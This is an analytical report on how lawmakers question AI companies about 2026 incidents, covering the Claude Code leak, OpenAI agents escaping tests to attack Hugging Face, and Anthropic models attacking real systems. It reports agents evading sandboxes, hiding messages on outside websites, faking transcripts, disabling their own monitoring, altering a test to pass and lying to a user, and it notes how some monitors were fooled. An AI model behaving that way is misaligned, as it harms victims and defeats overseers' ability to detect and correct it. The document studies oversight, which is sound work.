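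Anthropic blamed "human error in the CMS [content management system] configuration" and said its AI tools had played no part. It also blamed human error for the Claude Code leak. The two systems do different jobs, but both seem to have relied on someone remembering to keep material private. People at every company forget things, so a process that depends on memory will eventually fail.

Mistakes like Anthropic's are common. Nolan notes that in late 2025 Apple launched a redesigned App Store website with debugging files left active, which let anyone with a browser read the site's internal code. A lawmaker who presents one such slip as proof of unusual carelessness will be easy to rebut, but Anthropic would find it harder to explain why the same product leaked twice.

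### What Gottheimer asked for

In his letter of 2 April, Gottheimer made a national-security argument. According to Axios, he feared that Claude would be replicated, because it was a critical part of the country's national security operations. He pointed to the Chinese-backed group that had exploited Claude the year before, and said he worried that attackers would use Mythos in the same way. He also wanted Anthropic to do more against distillation by Chinese companies such as DeepSeek.

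Gottheimer opened the letter by taking Anthropic's side in another dispute. The Trump administration had blocked Claude from government contracts and declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation the company was fighting in court. Gottheimer wrote that the decision on contracts deeply concerned him and could set the country back in its AI race against China. This support is consistent with his concern about security, since anyone who wants the government to rely on Claude has good reason to want its developer to be secure. It also made it harder for Anthropic to dismiss the letter as an attack.

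But he tied a packaging mistake to the highest possible stakes, which may have drawn attention away from how Anthropic releases software. He told the company to explain the leaks and the changes to its safety policies. The specific questions Axios describes were about Claude's capabilities, the risks of malicious use, and how vulnerable it was to further outside attacks. Anthropic could answer these at length without saying who approves a Claude Code release.

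A later, narrower letter seems to have worked better. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic had given about 40 companies access to Mythos so that they could find and fix security flaws. Gottheimer objected that participants had to agree not to share their findings with other organisations, and he asked Anthropic to remove that restriction. *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026), published by his office, reports that Anthropic then announced exceptions for urgent threats. His office has an interest in crediting the letter, and the company may have had other reasons. Still, the request was specific enough that others could see whether Anthropic granted it.

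### Was it a security breach?

Anthropic said publicly that someone had made a mistake in packaging the release, and that this was "not a security breach". It gave Axios that statement on the day of the leak, and Axios reprinted it two days later beside Gottheimer's criticisms. The statement was therefore not a reply to his questions, although readers could easily take it for one.

The statement is accurate if "breach" means that an intruder got in, since nobody broke into Anthropic to get the code. But whether the company had adequate checks is a separate question from whether an outsider or an employee caused the loss, and the statement does not address it. A lawmaker who argues over the word "breach" is likely to lose the argument without learning anything about the checks.

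Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, also denied any breach or hack, but he attributed the leak to "process errors" connected with the company's fast release cycle, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Code Claude Leak Revealed At Least 8 Unreleased Features*. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote that the release had included a manual step that Anthropic should have automated better. ITPro quotes him as saying that the fault never lies with an individual but with "the process, the culture, or the infra".

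Cherny and Smith were describing a governance problem, though neither called it that. Cherny's rule against blaming individuals makes sense for engineers, because people who expect punishment hide their mistakes. A lawmaker can respect the rule and still ask which manager is responsible for the release process.

Nolan's report on the leak also includes a disagreement about whether Anthropic followed its normal release safeguards. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, thought someone had taken a shortcut around them, but Anthropic told Fortune that nobody had bypassed them. Anthropic's account was presumably meant to reassure, but it isn't obviously better for the company. It would mean that the safeguards lacked an effective check for a large debugging file, while Paz's would mean that one employee could publish the source code of a major product without anyone else's approval.

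Such a check is easy and inexpensive. npm can list everything in a package before it is published, and a short script can block any package that contains a source map. The leak is therefore better evidence of a weak process than a more unusual failure would be.

The Claude Code leak is much weaker evidence about how Anthropic protects its model weights, which is what would matter most for national security. Anthropic means the Claude Code package to be public and updates it often, so one careless release is enough to expose something. It does not intend to publish Claude's weights, and it can protect them with separate limits on who has access and how much data can leave its systems. But Smith blamed speed, and pressure to move fast could affect every team in the company. A lawmaker could reasonably ask whether the staff, tools or storage involved in the leak also help handle weights, which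 would make the leak much more serious.

### Could anyone copy Claude with the leaked code?

The leak made Claude Code easier to copy, not the Claude model itself, so Gottheimer's fear of replication is based on a mistaken assumption. According to Nolan, some of the tool's abilities come from the harness, the software around the model, so a competitor could use the code to improve a similar product that runs on a different model. The loss is commercial and probably limited. Outside developers had already worked out much of Claude Code from the compact version, as Axios noted, and OpenAI deliberately published the code of its own competing tool, Codex CLI, in 2025.

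A better security argument is the risk to people who use Claude Code. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so in a long session the tool condenses earlier material, a step called compaction. Ghaffary and Anderson quote several security experts, including the AI security company Straiker, which warned that attackers could now study compaction and write malicious instructions that survive it. They might then keep control of a session until it ends. Paz added that details of Anthropic's internal systems could help sophisticated attackers work around the models' safeguards.

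These were predictions, and Straiker sells protection against the kind of attack it described. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that monitors AI incidents, classified the leak as a hazard rather than an incident because no harm had yet occurred (OECD's *Anthropic's Claude Source Code Leak Reveals Ambitious AI Agent Capabilities* (2026)). Attackers could have studied the compact version before the leak, though with more effort. Even so, the warnings identify who could be hurt and how, unlike the replication argument. A lawmaker worried about national security could ask whether Anthropic changed the parts of Claude Code that the leak made easier to attack, and whether it warned government users.

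### Releases that companies chose to make

Anthropic published Claude Code's source code by accident. Lawmakers have also objected to deliberate releases, where the company has to defend its decision.

The oldest of these cases is the leak of Meta's language model LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta offered the model's weights to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. In June 2023 Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, then the chair and ranking member of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They argued that Meta should have expected the model to spread, given how little protection it had built into the release, and asked what risk assessment it had done beforehand.

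The fear of replication was justified here because the weights themselves had leaked. The senators were also right to ask how Meta had assessed the risks. Meta could not have stopped every recipient from sharing the files, but it chose how to distribute them, and a careful company would have had a risk assessment on file. The letter does not seem to have changed Meta's approach, since the company released the weights of the next version, Llama 2, to the general public the following month.

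In August 2025, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter about Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, organised by the campaign group PauseAI. Google had let the public use the model in March, about three weeks before it first published a system card, which reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The signatories said this broke safety and transparency commitments that Google had made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Google said it was keeping those commitments.

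Google had labelled the March version experimental, so the dispute was partly about when a model counts as released. The parliamentarians wanted Google to count from the day the public can use it, which is sensible because a model's risks do not depend on its label. The case is also unusually easy for an outsider to investigate, since anyone can compare the date a model became available with the date on its system card.

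The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is harder because the company itself published the damaging information. OpenAI launched the model on 3 September 2026, eight days after its technical report on the Hugging Face attack. On 9 September, Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman that OpenAI had itself described Astra as "less monitorable" and reported signs that the model concealed its reasoning when it knew it was being monitored. He asked why the company had deployed such a model only weeks after its agents "were caught in a rogue operation", and gave OpenAI until 24 September to answer.

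Blumenthal asked what OpenAI had done to assess two changes in Astra, "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth". Terms like these generally refer to designs in which a model repeats calculations internally without writing out the steps. Developers monitor their models partly by reading the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a task, and such designs leave them less to read. Blumenthal said that safety researchers, including some who had investigated the July attack for OpenAI, had warned that the changes could make it harder to detect abuse or to repeat such an investigation.

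This is the most persuasive part of his case. Outsiders could reconstruct much of the July attack because the agents had left readable records of their reasoning and messages. If the next model leaves fewer, a similar incident may be harder to notice and to explain afterwards. A model's written reasoning was never a complete account of why it acted, but even an incomplete record was very useful in August.

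OpenAI said in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that it would begin with a limited set of organisations before opening the model to paying users more widely. The public version also refuses advanced hacking requests. These limits reduce the danger from customers who want to misuse the model, but they do less to address the problem in July, when a model exceeded its instructions on its own.

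Blumenthal could ask his question only because OpenAI had disclosed an unflattering result. If every such disclosure leads to a hostile letter, companies may start to describe their results more vaguely. Lawmakers should still speak out about a dangerous release, but they should direct their criticism at the decision to deploy and make clear that the disclosure was right.

His question about deployment is also too easy to answer badly, since a company can reply with a paragraph about the model's benefits and safeguards. Elsewhere in the letter, he asked more directly about how OpenAI makes decisions. He wanted to know when the Safety and Security Committee, which makes recommendations to OpenAI's board, had learned of the summer's breaches, and whether the company had rejected or failed to carry out any of the committee's recommendations. But he did not ask whether the committee had reviewed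 Astra before launch, or how monitorable a model must be before OpenAI will release it.

If OpenAI had a minimum standard and someone waived it for Astra, that was a governance failure, and there should be a record of who decided and when. If OpenAI had no standard, nobody broke a rule, and the lawmaker would have a good argument for requiring a standard but a poor basis for accusing the company of ignoring its own safeguards.

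### What to find out before calling it a governance failure

A lawmaker should be able to name the specific control that ought to have stopped the release, since "security" is too broad an answer. For Claude Code, the control was a check on the package's contents, and perhaps a restriction on the storage behind it. For the exposed website files, it was the setting that made uploads public by default. For a deliberate release, it is usually an approval that depends on a test result or a finished document. The company may have had no control at all, which is a more serious finding than one employee's carelessness.

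It also matters who owned the control, meaning who had the authority to stop the release and the duty to keep the check working. Asking for a job title rather than a name is enough, and it avoids singling out a junior employee. For a deliberate release, a lawmaker should ask whether the person who could stop it was also responsible for meeting the launch date, since that person would have a strong reason to approve it. Ownership can be unclear when a supplier is involved. Anthropic described its content management system as an external tool but attributed the exposure to how the tool was configured, so a complaint about the supplier would probably be misdirected.

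It also matters whether the same control had failed before. The website files and the Claude Code source got out in the same week but through different systems, so neither exposure shows that Anthropic had ignored a warning about the other. The February 2025 leak is much more relevant, because it also involved Claude Code and apparently a similar mistake. Once a control has failed, managers know that it is weak, and a repeat raises the question of what they did about it.

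By this standard, the Claude Code leak probably was a governance failure, though a modest one. Cherny identified the manual step that failed, the tool had leaked before, and a simple automated check could have prevented another leak. Gottheimer's case would have been stronger if he had argued this and left out the replication of Claude. To settle the matter, Anthropic would have to say what caused the 2025 leak, what it changed afterwards, and who was responsible for making sure the change worked.

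## Writing questions a company can be held to

A lawmaker who knows which control failed still has to write a question that the company can't answer with mere reassurances. In August and September 2026, members of Congress sent four long lists of questions about the summer's incidents. The lists cover many of the same topics, so readers can fairly easily compare the wording and see which questions a company could evade.

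### Four lists of questions

On 10 August Casar and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, led the 29 House members who sent OpenAI 23 questions and the 22 who sent Anthropic 17. The Next Web's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* correctly counts 51 signatures on the two letters, but they belong to 29 people, because everyone who signed the Anthropic letter also signed the OpenAI one.

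Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI alone on 9 September with seven questions. Hawley sent the company 16 questions that week and asked for documents. The House members had allowed 14 days for a reply and Blumenthal allowed 15. Hawley set a deadline of 1 October, which gave OpenAI 22 or 23 days, depending on when his letter went out. Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* dates it 9 September, while *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) dates it 8 September.

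The table sorts the questions by what the lawmakers wanted to learn. For Hawley's letter, it relies on MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026).

| What they wanted to learn | House members to OpenAI | House members to Anthropic | Blumenthal to OpenAI | Hawley to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | "When did the agent achieve internet access?" | Similar questions for each incident | When OpenAI learned that agents were using other websites | A complete timeline with timestamps |
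| Identity of the models | Each model "by name and version" | Whether Anthropic uses the same models internally | Nothing | Every model involved |
| Monitoring | Whether the models disabled or evaded it | Why the contractor, Irregular, noticed nothing | How OpenAI missed nearly 20,000 posts by its agents | Application and moderation logs |
| Prior warnings | Whether anyone had warned the company | The same | All incidents in which agents escaped containment | Why tests continued after early signs of trouble |
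| Notice to victims and government | When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, and whether it told law enforcement | The same, for the affected companies | Why OpenAI had not disclosed the use of other sites | Nothing reported |
| Remedies | A commitment to "guarantee" no repeat | The same, and changes in work with contractors | Nothing | Measures to prevent a repeat |
| Remaining unknowns | "What does OpenAI still not know" about the incident | The same | Nothing | Nothing reported |

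Only the House members are known to have asked what the companies still did not know. The question is easy to include and awkward to dodge, because a company that claims to know everything may soon have to correct itself. The members also asked Anthropic whether it had found every unauthorised action by the models. A confident "yes" on 10 August would have been wrong, because Anthropic's first search had missed a fourth incident, from January, which the company found later that month.

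The 20,000 posts in Blumenthal's list came from an abandoned German website, where researchers had recently discovered that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had been writing to each other for weeks. Blumenthal and Hawley both asked whether OpenAI had limited what METR and Redwood Research could see in their investigation of the July attack. Hawley also requested the agreements that governed the investigators' work. Those agreements are better evidence than OpenAI's answer, because OpenAI signed them before anyone in Congress had raised the issue and would write its answer knowing what Blumenthal suspected.

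Hawley wrote two weeks after OpenAI published its technical report, and some of his questions asked about things the report already covered, such as how the agents reached the internet. Stanciuc argues that the useful questions by then were why OpenAI restarted its tests on 8 July, who authorised the restart, and whom the team told after noticing the agents' behaviour in May. Hawley did ask why testing continued. He also had some reason to ask about what was already in the report, because he thought OpenAI had redacted important details, and a deliberately false answer to a subcommittee chair's investigation could be a crime. Even so, it would have been more efficient to attach the published timeline and ask OpenAI to correct it and fill in specific gaps.

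The letter to Anthropic is weak in a different way, because much of it comes from the letter to OpenAI. The members asked whether "this forthcoming model" would undergo new safety tests, but they had not mentioned a forthcoming Anthropic model. They also asked whether the models were "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic had already said on 30 July that they were not. Questions like these make it easier for a company to look cooperative without answering the difficult ones.

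### What makes a question answerable

Lawmakers can hold a company to its answer if the question defines the event, sets a period, specifies what to count or date, and names a document that would confirm the answer. Few questions need all four, but a missing definition can seriously weaken a question.

In their first question to OpenAI, for example, the members asked when "the agent" began the test, got past OpenAI's security and reached the internet. They were relying on OpenAI's early statements, but some 1,200 agents turned out to be involved, so the question had several true answers, including 26 May and early July. OpenAI could have given the July date without lying, and the members would have gone on believing that the problem began that month.

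It would have been safer to ask for the first date in 2026 on which any OpenAI model reached the internet from a training or test environment without authorisation. That question doesn't depend on how many agents there were or which test they were taking. In general, a lawmaker who writes soon after an incident should assume the company's first account is incomplete and keep its details out of the questions.

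The word "OpenAI" needs a definition too. In question 10 the members asked when OpenAI first became aware that its models could get around sandboxes, and Blumenthal asked when it became aware that agents were using other sites. But different parts of OpenAI learned of the agents' behaviour at different times, so the company could defend more than one date. It would be better to ask when any employee first saw the behaviour, whom that person told, and when the manager with authority to stop the tests found out.

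The members did better in question 16 to OpenAI, where they asked how many previously unknown vulnerabilities the models had discovered during the incident and its evaluations. They also asked for the disclosure status of each one and whether OpenAI had told the software's maintainers and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps defend civilian networks. A company can answer this with a short table, and it has a good reason to be accurate because the maintainers and CISA would know if an entry was false.

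In his best question, Blumenthal asked whether METR and Redwood had "unrestricted access to the orchestration and prompt logs" throughout the operation, and if not, why not. Orchestration logs record how a company's software launched and directed the agents, and prompt logs record the instructions the agents received. Because he named the records and the period, the question has a yes or no answer, and the two outside organisations could contradict a false one. Questions about the number of earlier escapes, or about how OpenAI classified a model under its safety framework, need equally precise definitions.

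It also helps to ask one thing at a time, because a company can answer only the easiest part of a question under its number and appear to have answered all of it. The 23 questions to OpenAI have 33 lettered parts, and several of those contain more than one question. Question 7 covers the steps OpenAI was taking, a promise about the future, and whether it would keep working on AI that could improve itself.

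Some questions don't belong in a letter to a company. Hawley asked who is liable "when AI goes rogue", a fair question for Congress to debate but one that OpenAI can't settle with facts. He could instead have asked whether the company had compensated Hugging Face or the other victims, and whether its customer contracts exclude liability for what an agent does.

### How long to allow

Fourteen days is a short time to answer more than 50 points, many of them technical. OpenAI published its technical report two days after the House members' deadline and answered their letter a week late, on 31 August. Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) announced a new deadline of 15 September, which gave both companies only 13 days.

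A short deadline is useful because a company under no pressure can wait until the public loses interest, but a rushed answer can be less accurate. Anthropic has since said that wanting to disclose its incidents quickly limited its first analysis, parts of which it now regards as mistaken. A company given two weeks to answer everything may also truthfully reply that it is still investigating.

The letter should set several deadlines. Within days, OpenAI could have said when it contacted Hugging Face, which models it was testing and whether it had told CISA. Explaining why the agents behaved as they did could reasonably take a month or two. The letter should also ask the company to correct any wrong answer within a fixed number of days of discovering the error.

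When lawmakers set a deadline, their own schedule also matters. Hawley set OpenAI's deadline for the day after his subcommittee's hearing on 30 September, so the senators could not count on having the company's written answers when they questioned witnesses.

### Replacing the demand for a guarantee

In their letters, the House members asked both companies to commit to the guardrails needed to "guarantee an incident like this does not happen again". An honest company can't give that guarantee. If it makes the promise anyway, nobody can check it until it fails, and even then the company can argue that the new incident was not "like this" one. A company that doesn't answer gets bad press but reveals little. In his follow-up of 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI had been silent on the point.

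The demand has some political value, because a refusal is easy for voters to understand. But a lawmaker who wants to know whether OpenAI has reduced the danger could replace it with these questions:

1. By what routes did OpenAI's models reach the internet without authorisation between 12 May and 19 July 2026? For each route, give the date on which OpenAI closed it and provide the record of the test that confirmed this.
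2. Which events now require staff to stop an evaluation? Provide the written rule, the date it took effect, and the job title of the person who can approve a restart.
3. If OpenAI runs the records of the agents' activity from May to July through its current monitoring system, which actions does the system flag or block, and how quickly?
4. In the 30 days before this reply, how many alerts about unauthorised network access came from training and testing? What was the longest time before a person acted on one?
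5. Which of the changes that OpenAI promised in its August report are now in place? Give a completion date for each of the others.

The company can answer all of these without predicting the future. The third is probably the most informative, and Anthropic has shown it is practical by testing its monitoring against its own incidents. It found that its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. The filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July.

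Another group of monitors, which read the models' written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had reasoned that it was in a simulation, and this led the monitors to conclude that no one was being harmed. That result is more useful to a lawmaker than a guarantee, because it identifies a weakness that the company can fix and test again.

When a company reports how much it has reduced a risk, the lawmaker also needs to know the starting rate. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI has reported that its production safeguards make its models more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all agents would do so without safeguards. A hundredfold reduction leaves one in 200, which is still 50 among 10,000 agents, roughly the number OpenAI launched in July. If the starting rate were one in 10,000, the same reduction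 would leave a tiny risk of one in a million. A good follow-up question would cover both rates, the number of test runs behind them, and how high the rate would have to be for OpenAI to refuse to run a test.

These questions are narrower than the original demand. A company could answer all five well and still have an incident of a kind nobody had thought of, but a guarantee would not have prevented that incident either.

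### Question 16 to Anthropic

The best technical question in the four lists is question 16 in the letter to Anthropic. In it, Casar and his colleagues challenged the company's view that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. They objected that this view seemed to rest on the models' written reasoning, and cited Anthropic's own paper on the gaps in such reasoning, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*.

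They then asked whether Anthropic had analysed these runs in any other way, and listed four methods: activation probes, interpretability tools, classifiers that detect whether a model thinks it is being tested, and counterfactual re-runs. Activation probes are simple classifiers that look for a particular idea, such as "this is a test", in the numbers a model computes internally as it works. Interpretability tools are the wider family of methods for studying those numbers. In a counterfactual re-run, researchers restart the model from some point in the incident, change the evidence in front of it, and see whether it acts differently. If Anthropic had done none of this, the members wanted to know what made "a transcript-only inference strong enough to carry the classification".

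This question works well because Anthropic must either answer yes and produce results, or answer no and defend a claim that its own research has undermined. The members could ask it without proving Anthropic wrong. They only had to notice that an important conclusion rested on one kind of evidence and ask whether there was any more.

Anthropic later used several of these methods, and the results changed its mind. If Mythos 5 had attacked real systems only because it thought they were fake, clearer signs that they were real should have made it hold back. Anthropic re-ran the model with such signs added. The model acknowledged a greater risk of real harm but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed other copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the incident without the preceding context, and they were much more likely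 to conclude that the systems were real than the original had been. An analysis of the model's internal activity weakly suggested that it was sometimes less sure than it claimed.

Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment that it calls recklessness and biased reasoning. In biased reasoning, a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. Anthropic also says it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based only on the model's statements. The members had suggested almost the same thing in August. Their letter may not have caused the change, since Anthropic was already discussing an outside review with METR before they wrote.

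The question still overstated Anthropic's position. The members wrote that Anthropic "classifies" the incidents as operational failures, but it had said only that they were "closer to" that and that the line was not perfectly sharp. Quoting the exact words is safer, because a company can use most of its reply to correct a paraphrase like this. The members also treated the three incidents as one, although Anthropic had already reported that in one of them Opus 4.7 eventually recognised its target as real and continued the attack. A false belief that the internet was simulated could not explain all of that attack, and the members could have said so without new experiments.

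A lawmaker with no technical staff can use the same approach on simpler claims. For example, OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data. The lawmaker can ask which records OpenAI examined to establish this, which dates they cover, and whether any relevant records are missing.

### Should the companies publish their logs?

In both August letters, the members complained that the company had not released "the relevant logs" and asked it to do so publicly, but they didn't say which logs they meant. An AI company keeps transcripts of a model's reasoning and the commands it ran, network records of which systems connected to each other, alerts from its monitoring tools, the orchestration logs that Blumenthal mentioned, and staff messages sent during an incident. A company could publish one redacted transcript and claim to have released logs.

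With the right records, outsiders could establish when the agents first left their test environment, what they took, and when an alert first reached a person. They could also check the company's interpretation of its own models, which matters because Anthropic's first interpretation was wrong. Casar argued in his September letter to OpenAI that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for publication.

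In his letter to Anthropic the same day, Casar (2026) said that as long as the company withheld the logs, nobody outside it could evaluate its assurance that its production safeguards would have prevented the incidents. He was right that the assurance needs testing, but a tester would need to run the safeguards as well as read the logs.

The logs have limits as evidence. In July the agents found ways to make it look as though they had run different commands from the ones they ran. MeriTalk reported that about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful fakes, though METR said the faking was small in scale. An investigator would therefore want to compare the transcripts with records the agents could not alter, such as Hugging Face's own. Logs of a model's activity also cannot explain why managers let the tests resume on 8 July, so a lawmaker needs the staff messages as well.

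There are also good reasons not to publish everything. The transcripts contain working attacks on real systems, and some of the vulnerabilities may remain unpatched. They may also include credentials or the victims' private data, and publishing these would expose the victims a second time. Anthropic said it withheld most of its transcripts to protect the affected organisations.

The companies also have a commercial interest in secrecy. A large collection of reasoning by OpenAI's unreleased prototype could help a competitor, including through distillation. Companies tend to exaggerate this kind of harm, but it is real, and a lawmaker who worries about foreign companies copying American models should take it seriously.

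The demand for full public release was therefore too broad, at least in August. But most of these objections apply only to certain passages, and some no longer apply once the software is fixed and the credentials are replaced. Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others can build on its analysis. That release shows that a company can publish some of this material safely, and it will make it harder for Anthropic to argue that it can't do so again when the victims agree.

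### Ways to see the logs without publishing them

A committee can ask a company to give the logs to its staff in confidence. This protects victims and trade secrets, and lets staff compare the logs with the company's public account. The committee might later decide to publish the logs, so the company will probably want a written agreement on who can read them and how much warning it will get before publication. Staff may also lack the skill to interpret tens of thousands of messages between agents, in which case they would need outside experts bound by the same terms. Vulnerabilities are best left out until someone has fixed them, because Congress's own computers are also a target.

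A federal agency is a better recipient for information about those vulnerabilities. Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they need to assess OpenAI's models. Agencies like CISA already handle such secrets, but they answer to the president, so Congress might learn very little unless its members also asked for a report.

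Independent investigators can read more than committee staff and publish what they find, but their usefulness depends on the terms the company agrees to. Hawley complained that OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood only a short visit and a narrow period, and that they could not query the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity. Anthropic's later agreement with METR runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with the investigators. A lawmaker who accepts an outside investigation in place of the logs should ask for the agreement and check who chose the investigators and whether the company can remove anything from their report.

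These options work best in sequence. A committee could first ask for an index of the logs that lists each type of record, the dates it covers, and anything missing or altered. A company would struggle to justify refusing, because the index reveals no secrets. Staff could then use the index to request particular records in confidence. Once the company had fixed the vulnerabilities and consulted the victims, it could publish a redacted version of the logs. It should give a reason for each redaction and, if the reason is an unpatched flaw, a date when it will review the redaction.

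## Establishing whether incidents are part of a pattern

Once a company has explained one incident, a lawmaker will want to know whether there were others. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack but lists "whether this was part of a broader pattern" as an open question, as Casar reminded OpenAI in September.

A second incident deserves harder questions than a first because by then the company knew or should have known about the danger. It may also show that the fix for the first incident failed. When OpenAI rebuilt its package service in July, its agents found a new way onto the internet within days. When a fix fails that quickly, lawmakers can usefully ask who chose it and who checked that it worked.

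OpenAI may also have known, before its agents attacked Hugging Face, that they were communicating through other people's websites. According to Blumenthal, the researchers who found the posts on the abandoned German site suggest that OpenAI knew about the activity by June and took steps to cut off access. The researchers worked outside the company, so Blumenthal was right to ask OpenAI when it found out.

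### The same control or a different one

A simple test of whether two incidents are part of a pattern is whether a working fix for the first would have prevented the second. By this test, Anthropic's two Claude Code leaks, 13 months apart, look like a pattern. The second leak and the exposure of website files happened in the same week, but they don't look like a pattern because they involved different systems, and fixing one would not have protected the other. They could still share a deeper cause, such as pressure to release quickly, but a lawmaker would need evidence from both teams to show it.

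The test's result is less obvious for Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) covered the company's September disclosure of the fourth incident, which happened in January and involved an early version of the Opus 4.6 model. All four incidents happened in misconfigured exercises run by Irregular, so fixing the January fault properly would have prevented the other three. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* therefore treats them as one problem in the supply of evaluations rather than four independent model failures. That is right about the network settings, but the models' willingness to attack is a separate problem.

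As far as the public record shows, the same control failed repeatedly without alerting anyone. Anthropic found the January incident only in August, so nobody can accuse its managers of ignoring it in April. That would change if someone had seen odd network traffic earlier. Casar asked about this again in September, after Anthropic failed to answer the first time. The fourth incident went unnoticed for about seven months, longer than the three-month gap Casar had already criticised.

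Irregular's other clients had the same problem. OpenAI disclosed in August that one of its models had reached the internet through a misconfigured Irregular test and broken into a website. It also said Irregular had told it of related incidents at other labs. *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026) names Meta as one of the developers whose models were in the tests. After Anthropic's July report, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler had cautioned that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". By late August there was a pattern, but it was in one contractor's work, so it is weak evidence about developers that use other contractors or build their own tests.

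Two OpenAI incidents from October are harder to classify. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) describes both. On 3 October an agent that was turning employees' Slack feedback into test tasks had been told not to send messages. It applied this instruction to alerts from its own monitoring system and switched them off. On 6 October an agent running GPT-6 Astra moved some code to a new program and left out the monitoring, although another agent had warned that monitoring must stay on. A sub-agent also changed a test to check that monitoring was absent instead of present. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agent then falsely told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

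The agents made different mistakes, but in both cases nothing stopped a model from weakening the system monitoring it. OpenAI's remedy, an automatic reviewer that now halts attempts to disable monitoring, should cover both, so by the test above the two incidents are failures of the same control. OpenAI detected each incident the same day, but it also said that several earlier deployments had started without monitoring. House members had asked in August about reports that OpenAI's monitoring was disconnected during earlier tests, and in September Casar complained that OpenAI had not confirmed or denied those reports in any document. Lawmakers should now ask whether the reports and OpenAI's statement describe the same cases.

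### Three requests for a count

To find out how common such failures are, lawmakers asked the companies to count them. The House members asked how many times OpenAI's models had obtained unauthorised internet access from training or evaluation. They also asked both companies how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised boundary. According to Casar, neither company answered. Blumenthal asked OpenAI to list and describe every incident in which its agents "escaped containment and engaged in unauthorized activities". He quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time that related incidents had "been happening for a while".

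An honest company would give a different number in reply to each request. An agent that reached the internet and did nothing there belongs in the first House count but not in Blumenthal's, because his "and" requires the agent to have done something more. His wording may also omit an agent that was allowed online and then misused its access. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model that got round a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. If OpenAI had let that model use the internet, the model had not escaped. The second House question covers models at work inside the company, so it would probably include the October monitoring cases and miss the Hugging Face attack, which began in testing.

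Lawmakers also need to say whether attempts count. According to CyberScoop, the earliest relevant activity in OpenAI's technical report was on 8 May, when an agent without internet access received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files. The agent tried to get them through the package service, more than two weeks before any agent reached the internet that way. A count of successful escapes would omit this attempt.

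The same incident could also be counted twice. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, all of which *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes. In one, models used the package service as a message board during training, which may be part of the episode OpenAI had already reported in August.

For these reasons, Blumenthal's request for a list is better than a request for a number. If the list shows when each incident began, was discovered and became public, and which control failed, lawmakers can apply their own definition and count for themselves.

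### A rate from 141,006 runs

A count of incidents means little unless the lawmaker also knows how many chances there were for something to go wrong. Anthropic, for example, reported in July that it had found three incidents in 141,006 evaluation runs, or about 2.1 incidents per 100,000 runs. One of those incidents consisted of four runs against the same organisation, so the three incidents involved six runs, or about 4.3 per 100,000.

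The review may also have missed some incidents. If it detected only half of the affected runs, the true number would be 12. The denominator may also be too large, because the 141,006 runs are those in which Claude "could have" obtained internet access, and a run without a live connection could not have produced an incident of this kind. The last row of the table assumes, for illustration, that one run in ten had a live connection.

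| Assumption | Calculation | Rate per 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Each incident counts once | 3 ÷ 141,006 | 2.1 |
| Each affected run counts | 6 ÷ 141,006 | 4.3 |
| The review detected half of the affected runs | 12 ÷ 141,006 | 8.5 |
| As above, and a tenth of runs had live access | 12 ÷ 14,101 | 85 |

The highest estimate is 40 times the lowest, even though nobody has disputed the facts. Chance adds more uncertainty, because another 141,006 runs at the same underlying rate could easily produce one incident or five.

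Updating the rate to include the fourth incident requires a denominator larger than 141,006, because the incident came from a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Four incidents in 481 million is less than one per 100 million. This apparent rate is about 2,500 times lower than the earlier one, even though the company has found an additional incident, because the new total includes a huge number of transcripts from work that was never likely to go wrong in this way. Anthropic did not advertise such a figure, but another company could truthfully do so.

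The wider search also gives some idea of how much Anthropic's methods miss. It found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but a search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four one time in 16. These four may also be easier to find than others, because earlier searches had already found them. A better check would be to plant realistic fake incidents among the transcripts and see how many the search catches.

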